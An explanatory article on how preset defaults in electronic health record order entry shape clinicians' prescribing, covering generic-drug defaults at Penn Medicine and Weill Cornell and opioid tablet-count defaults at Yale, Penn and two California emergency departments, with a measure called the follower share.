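# Preselected defaults in electronic health record order sets and prescribing

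## What a default is in clinical order entry, and how its pull is measured

Clinicians read patients' charts and write orders in software called an electronic health record (EHR). The part of the EHR that handles orders for drugs, tests, scans and referrals is called order entry. Often part of an order is already filled in, such as a dose, a number of tablets or a check mark beside a test. Each of these is a default, a value or order that takes effect unless the clinician changes it. A software company, a hospital committee or the same clinician chose it earlier. To measure how defaults affect ordering, researchers have changed them in working clinics and hospitals and counted the orders that followed.

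Clinicians are a useful group for studying how experts behave when they must approve a machine's proposals, because they are trained, legally responsible, hurried, and free to change those proposals.

### One order, from search to signature

To prescribe a cholesterol drug in Oracle's EHR, a doctor following the steps in the company's *Search for and Add an Order* opens the patient's chart, chooses to add an order and types at least two letters of the drug's name. The software then lists suggestions, some with "order sentences", which are ready-made lines of details such as dose and frequency. She can pick one of these or just the drug's name, and if she picks just the name, the software fills in default details. The draft order then appears in a panel labeled Needs Attention. She reads any interaction warnings, completes the required fields and can switch to a cheaper alternative if the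 patient's insurance has one on file.

The draft order stays in the panel until the clinician selects Sign, and only then does it join the patient's existing orders (Oracle, *Sign an Individual Order*). If several drafts are waiting, the clinician can select every order on the page with a single checkbox and sign them together (Oracle, *Sign Multiple Orders*).

This short sequence contains several defaults. The dose and frequency are the obvious ones, and the pharmacy may be another. Search ranking can also create a default. If the doctor types or speaks her request into Oracle's search assistant, the software immediately puts the top result in the panel, where it stays unless she selects a different one.

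Clinicians also create their own defaults. *Customize Your Preference List for Efficient Ordering*, a staff guide from Brigham and Women's Hospital, suggests saving the same antibiotic twice under different names, each with its own dose and duration. One example in the guide is named "Cipro Sinus 5 days" but has a stored duration of ten days. A doctor who relied on the name would order a course twice as long as she intended.

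### The forms a default takes

Many orders are placed through order sets, which are prepared lists of orders for one situation, such as a hospital admission, that the clinician signs together. The table sorts the common designs by what happens if the clinician changes nothing. It includes active choice, which has no default, for contrast.

| Form | What the clinician finds | What happens if the clinician changes nothing |
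|---|---|---|
| Prefilled value | A number or setting already in a field | The value goes out with the signed order |
| Preselected order | A box in an order set, already checked | The order goes out when the clinician signs the set |
| List that shows some options first | Favored options at the top, others further down or behind a search | Nothing goes out, but the other options take more work to find |
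| Pended order | A complete draft | Nothing: the draft waits for a signature |
| Opt-out order | An order the system has already placed, with a way to cancel it | The order goes ahead |
| Active choice | A question or an empty field, with no answer marked | The clinician cannot proceed |

A pended order remains a draft until a clinician signs it, while an opt-out order goes ahead unless she cancels it. The two are easy to confuse because both arrive fully written and take only a moment to deal with. If the clinician is away for a week, the pended order will still be a draft when she returns, but someone will probably have already acted on the opt-out order.

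A preselected order falls between them. It needs a signature, but the clinician was going to sign the order set anyway, and one signature covers everything in it. Researchers often call this arrangement opt-out too. *Effect of a Default Order vs an Alert*, a trial of hepatitis C screening in hospital patients, uses the term for a test that came already ordered in the admission order set. Preselection can also be the default for the people who build order sets. In athenahealth's EHR, every order that a practice adds to a set is preselected unless the builder clears a box, according to the company's *Order Sets*.

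Pended orders are often prepared by a colleague. At the University of Iowa, nurses can send them to a clinician's inbox for signature, according to its *Orders Resource Pages*. *Protocol to evaluate sequential electronic health record-based strategies to increase genetic testing* describes a larger-scale version, in which a research team drafts referrals to a genetics service for eligible patients who have not responded to earlier messages. The clinician can sign these without opening each patient's visit record. The plan also uses accountable justification, which requires clinicians to type a reason before departing from the default, in this case by declining the referral. The referral still does nothing without a signature, but declining it takes more work than approving it.

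A pended order can result from another person's active choice. *Variations in Influenza Vaccination by Clinic Appointment Time* examines a flu vaccination program in which the EHR prompted medical assistants to accept or cancel a vaccine order before the patient saw the doctor. If the assistant accepted, the doctor found an order ready to review and sign.

Reviewers disagree a little about how forceful defaults are. Last, Buttenheim and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic review of clinician-directed nudges in healthcare contexts*, rank interventions by assertiveness, with information and reminders at the bottom and defaults near the top. Sant’Anna, Vilhelmsson and Wolf (2021), in *Nudging healthcare professionals in clinical settings*, worry instead that a passive design can change what clinicians do without their noticing. A checked box can be both assertive and unnoticed, because it determines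 the order unless someone objects and does nothing to draw attention to itself.

### Why people keep defaults

Researchers usually give four explanations, and they lead to different expectations about a trained expert.

The simplest reason defaults stick is effort. Changing a field takes a few clicks, and deciding what to put there takes thought. *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects* (Goldin and Reck, 2018) expresses one version of this trade-off as an inequality. A person chooses actively only if |Δu| > γ, where |Δu| is how much better one option is than the other for that person and γ is the burden of making the choice. Training reduces the thinking required, since a cardiologist already knows the usual dose of a common heart drug. It doesn't reduce the clicking, which is a greater burden when the waiting room is full. On this account, an expert overrides the default when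 it is clearly worse for the patient and leaves it when the difference looks small. Making orders easier to edit should weaken the default, and researchers can measure the work involved, as *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* does by counting keystrokes.

Clinicians may also treat a default as advice, supposing that someone competent picked the value for a reason. If so, experts should follow it less than novices do, at least within their own specialty, because they have better information of their own. Clinicians should also follow it less when they distrust whoever set it. This fits laboratory work by Altmann, Falk and Grunewald (2025), in which people's readiness to accept a default depended on how good their own information was and on whether the person who set it shared their interests. Some of the surgeons interviewed for *Surgeons’ Perspectives on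 Changing the Default Number of Doses for Opioid Prescriptions* also said that defaults are taken as advice, and some thought inexperienced colleagues would be influenced most.

*Decision Science Can Inform Clinical Trade-Offs Regarding Cardiotoxic Cancer Treatments* points out that people bear more personal responsibility for a result when they depart from the default. Licensed professionals have more reason than most people to care about that responsibility, so expertise might not weaken the default's pull as much as the advice account implies.

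When anchoring on a number, people start from the figure on the screen and adjust it too little. A surgeon who would enter 12 tablets in a blank field might cut a default of 30 to 20 and feel that she had used her judgment. Anchoring therefore predicts that defaults influence even the orders that experts change. The effect should be weak where training supplies a firm answer, such as a standard dose, and stronger where no exact answer exists. In reference dependence, a related effect, people treat the default as something they already have and judge the alternatives as gains or losses relative to it. Dinner, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Partitioning Default Effects*, tested this with a choice between two kinds of light bulb. People listed more arguments for whichever bulb was the default, and listed them earlier.

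The last explanation is that the clinician doesn't really look at the default. *The impact of computerised physician order entry and clinical decision support*, an interview study with hospital doctors and pharmacists, suggests that doctors may accept a wrong order because it matches the most common regimen, without checking it against the patient. If inattention is the cause, expertise doesn't prevent such errors and may make them more likely, because practice makes a task automatic. Defaults should also hold when the stakes are high, as long as nothing on the screen attracts the clinician's attention. We would not expect this if clinicians kept defaults only to save effort.

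The explanations can all be true at once, and the evidence for ranking them comes mostly from outside order entry. In *When and why defaults influence decisions*, Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) had coders rate earlier experiments and found that defaults were stronger when they looked like a recommendation or the status quo, but not when they were harder to change. They warn that few of those experiments deliberately varied how hard the default was to change. Effort therefore remains a plausible explanation in EHRs, where designs differ in the clicks and searches needed to change a default.

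It is also not settled whether knowledge weakens a default. In *Are experienced people affected by a pre-set default option*, Löfgren, Martinsson and colleagues (2011) offered carbon offsets to environmental economists registering for a conference and found no significant effect of the default. But 240 participants split across three versions of the form were too few to rule out an effect of ten percentage points. The economists were also making a single purchase, whereas clinicians may write dozens of orders a day.

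### The follower share

The follower share measures a default's pull so that defaults can be compared across drugs, tests and hospitals. It is the ordering rate with the default on minus the rate with it off, and it estimates the proportion of decisions the default determines.

Suppose a hospital's admission order set includes a certain blood test, and the hospital can have the list open with the test's box checked or unchecked. Every decision about the test then belongs to one of three kinds:

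- **Always order.** The clinician orders the test whichever way the box starts. Call the share of such decisions *a*.
- **Never order.** The clinician leaves the test out either way. Call this share *n*.
- **Follow the default.** The clinician orders the test if the box starts checked and not otherwise. Call this share *f*.

The three shares add up to 1. When the box starts unchecked, the only orders come from the always-order decisions, so the ordering rate is *a*. When it starts checked, the followers join them and the rate is *a* + *f*. Subtracting leaves the followers:

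follower share = (*a* + *f*) − *a* = *f*

Statisticians sort people the same way in trials where some ignore the treatment they were offered. *Decomposing Treatment Effect Variation* (2016) calls the groups always takers, never takers and compliers, and estimates their shares in this way.

Suppose clinicians order the test for 30 percent of patients when the box starts unchecked and for 80 percent when it starts checked. Then *a* is 30 percent, *n* is the 20 percent who go without the test even when the box starts checked, and the follower share is 50 percent. Only these totals can be observed. No particular order can be identified as a follower's, because each decision happens under only one version of the list.

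Goldin and Reck suggest looking at the decisions that do not change with the default, on the assumption that these reflect what people actually want. In the example, these are half of all decisions (30 percent order the test either way and 20 percent decline it either way), and clinicians order the test in 60 percent of them. What clinicians would want in the other half is unknown. Under the same assumptions, the data show only that clinicians favor the test for between 30 and 80 percent of patients, so the 80 percent ordering rate is an upper limit on how often they want it. The share of decisions that follow the default also does not show which patients needed the test.

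An unchecked box is also a default, in favor of no test, so the follower share measures the effect of switching between two defaults, not how far either one moves clinicians from the choice they would make without a default. The follower share also works best for yes-or-no decisions. The surgeon who cut the default of 30 tablets to 20 is counted as rejecting it, even though it influenced how many she prescribed.

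The subtraction also depends on two assumptions. The first is that the two sets of decisions differ only in the default, with no differences in patients or clinicians and no trend over time. The second is that nobody defies the default by ordering the test only when the box starts unchecked. If 5 percent of decisions were defiant in this way, the same rates of 30 and 80 percent would come from 25 percent always ordering, 55 percent following the default and 15 percent never ordering. The subtraction would still give 50, because it yields followers minus defiers. Defiance seems unlikely over a blood test, but more plausible where clinicians suspect that a default exists to save money. Economists are working on ways to avoid the second assumption. *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity* (2026) replaces it with a comparison of two framings of a nudge, which may provoke different amounts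 of defiance.

### Separating the default from everything else

The simplest study design compares the months before a change with the months after. It is also the most common. Last and colleagues found that 23 of the 39 clinician studies in their review used this design, while 14 were randomized trials. But medical practice also changes for other reasons. If a hospital lowered its preset number of opioid tablets while doctors everywhere were growing wary of opioids, prescriptions would have shrunk with or without the new setting. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* had to account for such a decline.

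Difference-in-differences accounts for background trends by adding a comparison group that did not get the new default. The estimate is the change in the group that got the default minus the change in the comparison group over the same period. In the blood test example, suppose ordering rose 50 points, from 30 percent in the year before the box was prechecked to 80 percent in the year after. Over the same two years, ordering rose from 35 to 45 percent at a neighboring hospital that did not change its list. Ten of the 50 points then look like a general trend, and the estimated follower share drops to 40 percent. The hospitals need not start at the same level, but their ordering rates must have been following the same trend. If the first hospital also ran a teaching campaign when it prechecked the box, the estimated effect of the default would wrongly include the campaign's effect.

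Randomization gives better protection, but randomizing individual patients is awkward because the same doctor would see the box checked in one chart and unchecked in the next, and might carry a habit from one to the other. A stepped-wedge trial instead randomizes the date on which each site starts the intervention. Every site eventually gets it, which administrators tend to like. With three hospitals, one might switch in March, another in June and the last in September. In April, the first hospital can be compared with the two that do not yet have the new default, and each hospital can also be compared with itself before the switch. The analysis must still account for calendar time, because more hospitals have the default on in later months, and a trend that raised ordering everywhere would otherwise be mistaken for an effect of the checked box.

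## Generic drugs by default at Penn Medicine

Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, has twice changed its order entry defaults to get doctors to prescribe more generic drugs. A generic is a cheaper equivalent of a brand-name drug, with the same active ingredient. The first change, in 2012, raised generic prescribing by about 5 percentage points, and the second, in 2014, raised it by about 23, although in both cases doctors could order the brand with only one extra click.

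### The 2012 search list

*Generic medication prescription rates after health system-wide redesign of default options* (Patel, Day, Halpern and colleagues, 2016) describes two designs of the drug search list. Originally, a doctor who searched for a brand-name drug saw the brand-name options first and the generic equivalents below them. In January 2012, Penn changed the list for doctors in general internal medicine. The same search then showed only generics, and the doctor had to click another tab to see the brands.

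Family medicine doctors kept the old list, so Patel and colleagues (2014), in *Using default options within the electronic health record*, could use a difference-in-differences analysis to compare two internal medicine clinics with two family medicine clinics. They tracked 255 doctors' prescriptions for beta-blockers (for the heart and blood pressure), statins (for cholesterol) and proton-pump inhibitors (for stomach acid) from June 2011 to September 2012. The doctors wrote about 9,000 prescriptions for these drugs before the change and 12,443 after it, according to Penn Today, the university's news site.

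| Drugs | Rise in generic prescribing, relative to family medicine (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 5.4 | 2.2 to 8.7 |
| Beta-blockers | 10.5 | 5.8 to 15.2 |
| Statins | 4.0 | 0.4 to 7.6 |
| Proton-pump inhibitors | 2.1 | −3.7 to 8.0 |

The result for proton-pump inhibitors was not statistically significant, but the confidence interval was wide and easily included the estimate for statins, so the default may have increased generic prescribing for proton-pump inhibitors too.

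Before the change, the internal medicine doctors prescribed generics 75 to 80 percent of the time. That left room for an increase of 20 to 25 percentage points, and the new list produced about a quarter of it. The family medicine doctors started a little higher, at 81 to 86 percent, but the two groups' earlier trends were similar.

Attending physicians, who have finished their training, responded to the default about as much as the whole group did. The results for residents, who are still in training, were too imprecise to show whether they responded more than attendings.

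### The 2014 checkbox

In November 2014, Penn Medicine added a checkbox labeled "dispense as written" to the prescription screen for every specialty. If the doctor left the box unchecked, the prescription defaulted to the generic whenever there was one.

Patel and his coauthors tracked prescriptions of oral drugs for ten common conditions. The share written for generics rose from 75 percent to more than 98 percent, according to Penn Medicine's announcement of the results. That is a follower share of about 23 percent. More than nine in ten prescriptions that would previously have been for a brand-name drug were now for a generic.

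This before-and-after comparison had no control group, so its design is weaker than that of the 2012 study. But the rate had been steady at around 75 percent and jumped as soon as the checkbox appeared, which a gradual trend toward generics would not explain.

Weill Cornell Medical College in New York had a similar experience with nearly the same design. From November 2009, its software replaced any brand-name drug a clinician selected with the generic, unless the clinician clicked "dispense as written". Malhotra, Ancker and colleagues (2012), in *Promoting Generic Medication prescribing by Order Interface Redesign*, compared the year before with the year after, using close to a million new prescriptions by 886 clinicians. Generics rose from 28.2 to 65.2 percent of the total. The final figure is lower than Penn's, probably because the total included drugs with no generic version. Clinicians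 insisted on a brand over an available generic in only 2.1 percent of orders.

The effect at Penn could have faded if doctors had gradually got into the habit of checking the box. Olshan and colleagues (2018) followed it up, and it had lasted. Penn Medicine's *Default Options to Increase Generic Prescribing Rates* reports that the higher rate held two and a half years later, and estimates the savings over that time at more than $32 million. (That page treats the two redesigns as one. It describes the 2012 search list but gives the results of the 2014 checkbox.)

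### Why the checkbox did so much more

Suppose a doctor wants to prescribe atorvastatin, a common statin, and types the name she remembers, which is the brand name Lipitor.

| | Original screen | 2012 search list | 2014 checkbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| What she finds | Lipitor first, generics below | Generics only, with brands on another tab | Lipitor is still available to pick |
| How she sends the brand | Picks Lipitor | Opens the other tab and picks Lipitor | Picks Lipitor and checks "dispense as written" |
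| What goes out if she picks Lipitor and does nothing more | Lipitor | Lipitor | Generic atorvastatin |

The last row probably explains most of the difference. With the 2012 list, a doctor who didn't see the word she had typed could open the other tab, find Lipitor there and sign for it, even if she had no preference about who made the drug. With the 2014 checkbox, she could pick Lipitor out of habit and the software would send the generic unless she checked a box specifically requesting the brand.

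Effort alone can't account for this, because opening a tab and checking a box are about equally easy. A doctor might open the tab just to find a familiar name, but she would have little reason to check the box unless she wanted the brand.

This explanation is partly an inference, because nobody at Penn tested the two designs side by side. The clinics, drugs and years also differed, and some orders may never have passed through the search list. At Weill Cornell, for instance, renewals followed a separate path that the redesign didn't change. But Weill Cornell's records support the explanation. The software there stored each clinician's first selection, and the records show that it switched a brand to a generic in a third of all orders. Clinicians kept the brand in another 2.1 percent of orders, so the software switched about 94 percent of the brand selections that it could have switched.

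The same figures suggest that clinicians' habits hardly changed. If a third of orders were switched to generics and generics made up 65 percent of the total, clinicians selected a generic themselves in about 32 percent of orders, compared with 28 percent the year before. They mostly went on choosing brand names, and the software switched many of those orders to generics. Malhotra and colleagues point out that brand names are designed and marketed to be memorable, while generic names are hard to recall. Many clinicians were probably using the brand name simply as the name of the drug.

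### What the pharmacy would have done anyway

Patients prescribed a brand-name drug often receive a generic instead. Every US state has a law to encourage this, as Socal, Bai and Anderson (2021) explain in *Factors Associated With Prescriptions for Branded Medications in the Medicare Part D Program*. Some of these laws require pharmacists to fill a brand-name prescription with a generic (mandatory substitution), while others only allow it (permissive substitution). Under either type, a doctor can generally prevent the switch by writing "dispense as written", and a patient can ask for the brand.

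Pharmacies record the reason for their choice of product as a dispense-as-written code, from 0 to 9. Code 0 means the prescription indicated no choice, code 1 means the prescriber asked for the brand, and code 2 means the patient asked for it.

Socal and colleagues examined 169 million claims from 2017 for drugs available as both brand-name and generic versions. The claims came from a sample of people in the drug program of Medicare, the public insurance that mainly covers Americans over 65. Pharmacies dispensed generics for 95.1 percent of the claims. Doctors had requested the brand-name drug in 16.9 percent of the rest, or less than 1 percent of all claims.

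At Penn, by contrast, about 25 percent of prescriptions were for brands before the checkbox. If pharmacies had filled Penn's prescriptions the way they filled Medicare's, only about 5 in 100 patients would have received a brand. So although the checkbox changed 23 of every 100 prescriptions, it probably changed what the patient received in at most 5. The number may well be lower, since some patients would have asked for the brand regardless. The comparison is rough because Medicare's patients are older, the mix of drugs is different, and the claims date from three years after Penn's change.

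The $32 million estimate warrants the same caution, because a generic prescription saves money only if the pharmacy would otherwise have dispensed the brand. Any estimate that counted every changed prescription as a saving would be much too high.

Much of the remaining potential savings involves drugs on which doctors have firm views. Lamictal, a brand of the epilepsy drug lamotrigine, accounted for 2 percent of claims for ordinary lamotrigine tablets, but Medicare paid an average of $1,048 per Lamictal claim, compared with $5 for the generic. Doctors had specifically requested the brand in 81 percent of the Lamictal claims. Eight of the ten drugs with the largest share of brand-name fills explained by doctors' requests treat epilepsy. Doctors generally avoid switching patients with epilepsy between products because a small difference in how the body absorbs the drug could cause poisoning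 or a seizure.

Medicare would have spent $997 million less in 2017 if pharmacies had filled all of doctors' requests for brand-name drugs with generics, according to Socal and colleagues, although their figure ignores rebates from manufacturers. A default like Penn's would probably save only part of this, since doctors who request brand-name drugs are the most likely to check the box to opt out. Some of these drugs might be better left out of the default, and Malhotra and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider exempting drugs for which small differences in dose matter.

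### The thyroid exception

Levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone, stood out at Penn. Doctors opted out of the generic 22 percent of the time to prescribe Synthroid, a well-known brand, compared with about 2 percent for most drugs. The checkbox was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from what doctors or their patients thought of the drug. This fits Goldin and Reck's account, in which people override a default when the difference between the options matters more to them than the trouble of choosing.

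It is less clear that the doctors were right. Penn Medicine's announcement describes Synthroid as "known to have different hormone levels" from the generic, but studies of patients have found little or no difference in results:

- *Comparative Effectiveness of Generic vs Brand-Name Levothyroxine in Achieving Normal Thyrotropin Levels* compared 4,570 matched patients who were starting treatment. Thyrotropin is the hormone that doctors measure to check the dose. It reached a normal level within three months in 75.4 percent of patients on the generic and 76.9 percent of those on a brand, which was not a significant difference.
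- Another comparison, which HCPLive reported, did favor Synthroid. Treatment was inadequate for 20.9 percent of patients on Synthroid and 22.6 percent of those on the generic. Taken at face value, this means that about 60 people would have to take the brand for one more of them to be adequately treated.
- Some doctors worry less about generics as such than about patients getting a different manufacturer's version at each refill. In a study that the American College of Cardiology summarized in *Generic Levothyroxine Switching and Thyrotropin Levels* (2022), 84.5 percent of patients who switched between generics had normal levels, as did 82.7 percent of those who stayed on the same one.

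Doctors elsewhere shared the Penn doctors' doubts about generic levothyroxine. The FDA notes that doctors prescribe it far less often than the 90 percent or so typical of generics, and suggests that the reason may be social or institutional concerns rather than evidence about how well it works. The opt-outs at Penn show that doctors will override a default they strongly believe is wrong, but not that their beliefs were well founded.

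### An easy case

Apart from exceptions like these, generic drugs are a very easy test of a default. The generic and brand-name versions are nearly equivalent, so a doctor who accepts the generic without looking rarely does any harm. Few doctors care which company makes the pill, and both the pharmacist and the patient can ask for something else later.

Patel, Volpp and Asch (2018), in *Nudge Units to Improve the Delivery of Health Care*, see opportunities for defaults and similar designs where people agree on what doctors should do, but say such agreement is often hard to find in medicine. They had no reason to exaggerate this difficulty, since all three helped launch the Penn Medicine Nudge Unit in 2016 to develop and test these designs, and they recommend that most health systems build similar expertise.

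Because the options are so similar, we can also infer little from Penn's 98 percent about how carefully doctors read their orders. A doctor who noticed the generic and was happy with it left the same record as one who never looked at the checkbox.

Defaults have had a similarly strong effect on the number of days a prescription lasts, another choice on which doctors seem to have few strong views. In *Change in Default Prescription Length and Statin Prescribing Behavior*, a new default raised the share of statin prescriptions written for 90 days from 70.7 to 91.7 percent. The adjusted increase relative to levothyroxine, the comparison drug, was 20.3 percentage points. Before the change, Black and Hispanic patients, people on Medicaid (public insurance for people with low incomes) and people in poorer areas were less likely to get the longer supply. Afterwards these gaps closed, except that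 Hispanic patients still trailed non-Hispanic white patients by 6.9 points, down from 19.9. The earlier gaps probably did not reflect careful judgments about individual patients, since changing the default removed most of them.

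## Preset tablet counts for opioids

A doctor who prescribes an opioid painkiller after an injury or an operation has to decide how many tablets the patient takes home. Too few may leave the patient in pain, while too many leave spare tablets that someone else may misuse, and patients who get larger prescriptions are more likely to become long-term users. Textbooks don't give an exact number, so order entry systems often fill one in. *Opioid Rx Drop When Default EMR Settings Change* (George, 2020) cites a national survey in which 10 percent of emergency departments had a default of 30 tablets, which Kit Delgado, a Penn emergency physician who worked on the survey, called "way too high". (EMR, or electronic medical record, is another name for an EHR.)

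A doctor could accept a generic-drug default with little consequence for the patient, but the number of opioid tablets matters more. Because that number can take many values, researchers can measure how much a default changes it as well as whether it does. At Yale and Penn, a new default moved roughly 23 of every 100 prescriptions to exactly the preset number. In a randomized trial in California, however, the average prescription changed by only about a fifth of a tablet for each tablet added to the default.

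### Yale's cut from 30 pills to 12

In May 2017, Yale's health system lowered its default opioid prescription from 30 pills to 12, enough for one pill every six hours for three days. Chiu, Jean and colleagues (2018), in *Association of Lowering Default Pill Counts in Electronic Medical Record Systems*, compared prescriptions before the change with those in the three months after it. They looked at patients who had one of the ten most common operations and went home by the day after surgery.

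| | Default of 30 | Default of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Median prescription | 30 pills | 20 pills |
| Prescriptions for exactly 30 pills | 40% | 13% |
| Prescriptions for exactly 12 pills | 2% | 25% |

The share of prescriptions written for exactly 12 pills rose from 2 percent to 25 percent, so by this measure 23 percent of prescriptions followed the default. The study had no comparison group, but a general trend toward smaller prescriptions would have spread them over many pill counts and is unlikely to explain such a large rise at 12.

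The old default of 30 pills had been just as influential. Two in five prescriptions were for exactly 30 pills, and about two-thirds of those disappeared after the default changed to 12. Most of the surgeons who prescribed 30 apparently had no particular reason for choosing that number. They did not all switch to 12, however. The new median was 20, which had never been the default.

Coppersmith, Sznol and colleagues (2024), in *The persistent benefits of decreasing default pill counts for postoperative narcotic prescriptions*, studied 191,379 operations at the system's seven hospitals from the month of the change to the end of 2021. They converted each prescription to its morphine equivalent to compare different drugs and strengths. The average prescription fell from the equivalent of 32 oxycodone tablets in 2017 to 21 in 2021.

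Much of that later decline probably had causes other than the default. While the default stayed at 12 tablets, the share of prescriptions for fewer than 12 rose from 17.8 to 34.6 percent. The share for exactly 12 rose less, from 14.2 to 23.8 percent. A default of 12 should, if anything, make smaller prescriptions larger. Doctors across Connecticut were also growing more cautious, and the number of opioid prescriptions in the state fell by 20 percent over the same years. Coppersmith and colleagues acknowledge that they could not separate these influences, although they argue that no other measure at Yale reached as many prescribers as the default did. Surgeons did not, however, drift back to prescribing 30 tablets.

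### Penn's default of 10, and the prescriptions that grew

Until 2015, the software in two emergency departments at Penn had no default number of opioid tablets, so clinicians had to enter the quantity themselves. The new EHR introduced a default of 10 tablets, with 20 as the second option. Delgado, Shofer and colleagues (2018), in *Association between Electronic Medical Record Implementation of Default Opioid Prescription Quantities*, examined 3,264 prescriptions for a common combination of oxycodone and acetaminophen over the 41 weeks around the switch. The share for exactly 10 tablets rose from 20.6 to 43.3 percent.

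One department switched four weeks before the other, so for those weeks a department with the default could be compared with one without it. In that comparison, the share of prescriptions for 10 tablets rose by 27.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 17.4 to 37.5), which a general trend cannot explain. However, the rest of the software changed on the same day as the default, so the new screens may have contributed to the rise.

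The average number of tablets did not change significantly. *Association Between Electronic Medical Record Implementation* (2018), a research brief from LDI, Penn's health economics institute, gives the full distribution, which helps explain why.

| Tablets | No default | Default of 10 | Change (points) | Rough effect on the average (tablets) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 20.4% | 15.4% | −5.0 | +0.2 |
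| Exactly 10 | 20.6% | 43.3% | +22.7 | 0 |
| 11 to 19 | 33.5% | 20.1% | −13.4 | −0.7 |
| Exactly 20 | 22.8% | 16.1% | −6.7 | −0.7 |
| More than 20 | 2.8% | 5.1% | +2.3 | +0.4 |

The last column is an estimate that assumes a typical prescription was for 6 tablets in the lowest group, 15 in the middle and 28 in the highest. On those assumptions, the average fell by only about 0.7 of a tablet, although the share of prescriptions at the default more than doubled.

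Some prescriptions for fewer than 10 tablets almost certainly rose to 10. These smaller prescriptions became a quarter less common, but they should have become more common if clinicians had only been growing more cautious about opioids. The net changes suggest that about a fifth of the prescriptions that moved to 10 were increases from smaller amounts. The totals do not show which patients got more tablets because of the default.

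The increase at the top of the range seems to have come from some clinicians rejecting the first default and then accepting a second. A clinician who wanted neither 10 nor 20 tablets could edit one of those orders or click "Database Lookup", which brought up a version preset to 28. Before the switch, 4 percent of prescriptions for more than 20 tablets were for exactly 28. Afterwards half were, which accounts for essentially all of the increase in that group.

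LDI recommends setting the default at the lowest number of tablets that clinicians already prescribe, so that it does not encourage anyone to prescribe more. It also recommends lowering system-wide defaults, such as the 28-tablet one.

### The California trial

Yale and Penn each tested one new default tablet count, while Montoy, Coralic and colleagues (2020), in *Association of Default Electronic Medical Record Settings*, randomly assigned several in two emergency departments. Fernandez (2020), in *Opioid Prescriptions Affected by Computer Settings*, identifies these as the departments at UCSF Medical Center in San Francisco and Highland Hospital in Oakland. The default had been 20 tablets at UCSF and 12 at Highland.

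For 20 weeks between November 2016 and July 2017, the researchers changed the default every four weeks for three common opioids: oxycodone, oxycodone with acetaminophen, and hydrocodone with acetaminophen. In each period the field showed 5, 10 or 15 tablets or was blank. With five periods and four settings, each drug had one setting twice. Nobody told the clinicians about the study or the changes, and they could enter any number. The researchers also counted prescriptions for eight weeks before and eight weeks after, with the old defaults in place. Two other studies each compared prescriptions in one emergency department before and after it removed its default: *By Default* (Santistevan, Sharp and colleagues, 2018) and *Reduction in Opioid Prescribing After Removal of Electronic Health Record Defaults* (Lord, Walker and colleagues, 2026).

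In all, 104 clinicians wrote 4,320 prescriptions. For each extra tablet in the default, they prescribed 0.19 more tablets on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.15 to 0.22. To see what this means for a hospital that cuts its default from 20 tablets to 10, multiply the ten-tablet cut by the slope:

10 × 0.19 = 1.9 fewer tablets per prescription

The average before the trial was 14.8 tablets, according to HCPLive's *Altering EHR Settings Reduces Amount of Prescribed Opioids* (2020). On that figure, the default would fall by half and the average prescription by about 13 percent.

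Even that estimate may be too high. Healio's *Default EMR settings improve opioid prescribing practices* (2020) reports that, in a direct comparison, clinicians prescribed 1.2 fewer tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 20 (confidence interval 0 to 2.2). The slope also fell to 0.08 in a model that adjusted for other factors, which would predict a reduction of only 0.8 of a tablet.

The researchers randomly assigned defaults of 5, 10 and 15 tablets in both departments, but the old default of 20 appeared only at UCSF and the old default of 12 only at Highland. Any comparison involving 12 or 20 therefore partly compares two hospitals with different patients and habits. This might explain why, in the trial's one backward result, clinicians prescribed 1.4 more tablets with a default of 10 than with a default of 12.

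The randomly assigned defaults allow a cleaner comparison. Clinicians prescribed 1.8 fewer tablets with a default of 5 than with a default of 15, or 0.18 fewer per tablet of difference, which is close to the overall slope of 0.19. But they also prescribed 1.8 fewer with a default of 5 than with 10, so moving the default between 10 and 15 made almost no difference to the average. Because the overall slope averages an uneven response, a hospital should be wary of applying it to a particular change.

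### How many prescriptions can move while the average barely does

A rise of 23 points at the default seems to describe a much stronger effect than a fifth of a tablet per tablet. The two results are compatible, because they measure different things. The height of the pile at the default depends on how many prescriptions move there. The average also depends on how far they move:

change in the average = share of prescriptions that move × average distance they move

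Suppose 23 of every 100 prescriptions at Yale went from 30 pills to 12. The average would fall by 0.23 × (30 − 12), or about 4 pills. George reports that the amount prescribed in the Yale study fell by more than 15 percent, which is roughly in line with this estimate. At Penn, a similar share of prescriptions changed, but the average hardly did, because most had been for between 11 and 20 tablets and some increased.

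By the same formula, the California slope of 0.19 tablets per tablet of default would result if 19 percent of prescriptions always used the default number and the other 81 percent were unaffected by it. That 19 percent is not far from the follower shares at Yale and Penn.

Clinicians are unlikely to divide so neatly, however. A doctor who has about 12 tablets in mind may accept a default of 10 or 15 as close enough, but will probably change a default of 30, as Goldin and Reck's inequality implies. Doctors like this increase the number of prescriptions at exactly the default without changing the average much, because they would have prescribed a similar number anyway.

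A doctor who anchors on a high default and reduces it by too little raises the average tablet count without adding to the prescriptions written for exactly the default number. The California slope includes both these doctors and those who accept the default, and the two groups can't be separated using the average alone. A hospital that wants to know how its default affects prescribing needs the whole distribution of tablet counts, as in Penn's table.

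After the change, most opioid prescriptions were for a number of tablets other than the default (57 percent at Penn and 75 percent at Yale). By contrast, more than 98 percent of prescriptions at Penn were for generics once the checkbox made them the default. Doctors seem to have had stronger views about how many opioid tablets a patient needed than about whether a statin was generic or brand-name.

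### The Bronx trial and the falling trend

Before-and-after studies of opioid defaults tend to look encouraging, but opioid prescriptions were shrinking anyway. *Influences of Software Changes on Oxycodone Prescribing* describes an Australian emergency department that changed its preset quantities; its oxycodone prescriptions were 4.55 tablets smaller in 2021 than in 2019. *Effect of Changing Electronic Health Record Opioid Analgesic Dispense Quantity Defaults* (Bachhuber, Nash and colleagues, 2021) lists ten earlier studies in which prescriptions shrank after a hospital introduced or lowered a default, sometimes alongside other measures. One is *Implementing Electronic Health Record Default Settings to Reduce Opioid Overprescribing* (Zivin, White and colleagues, 2019), a pilot of a 15-pill default in two health systems.

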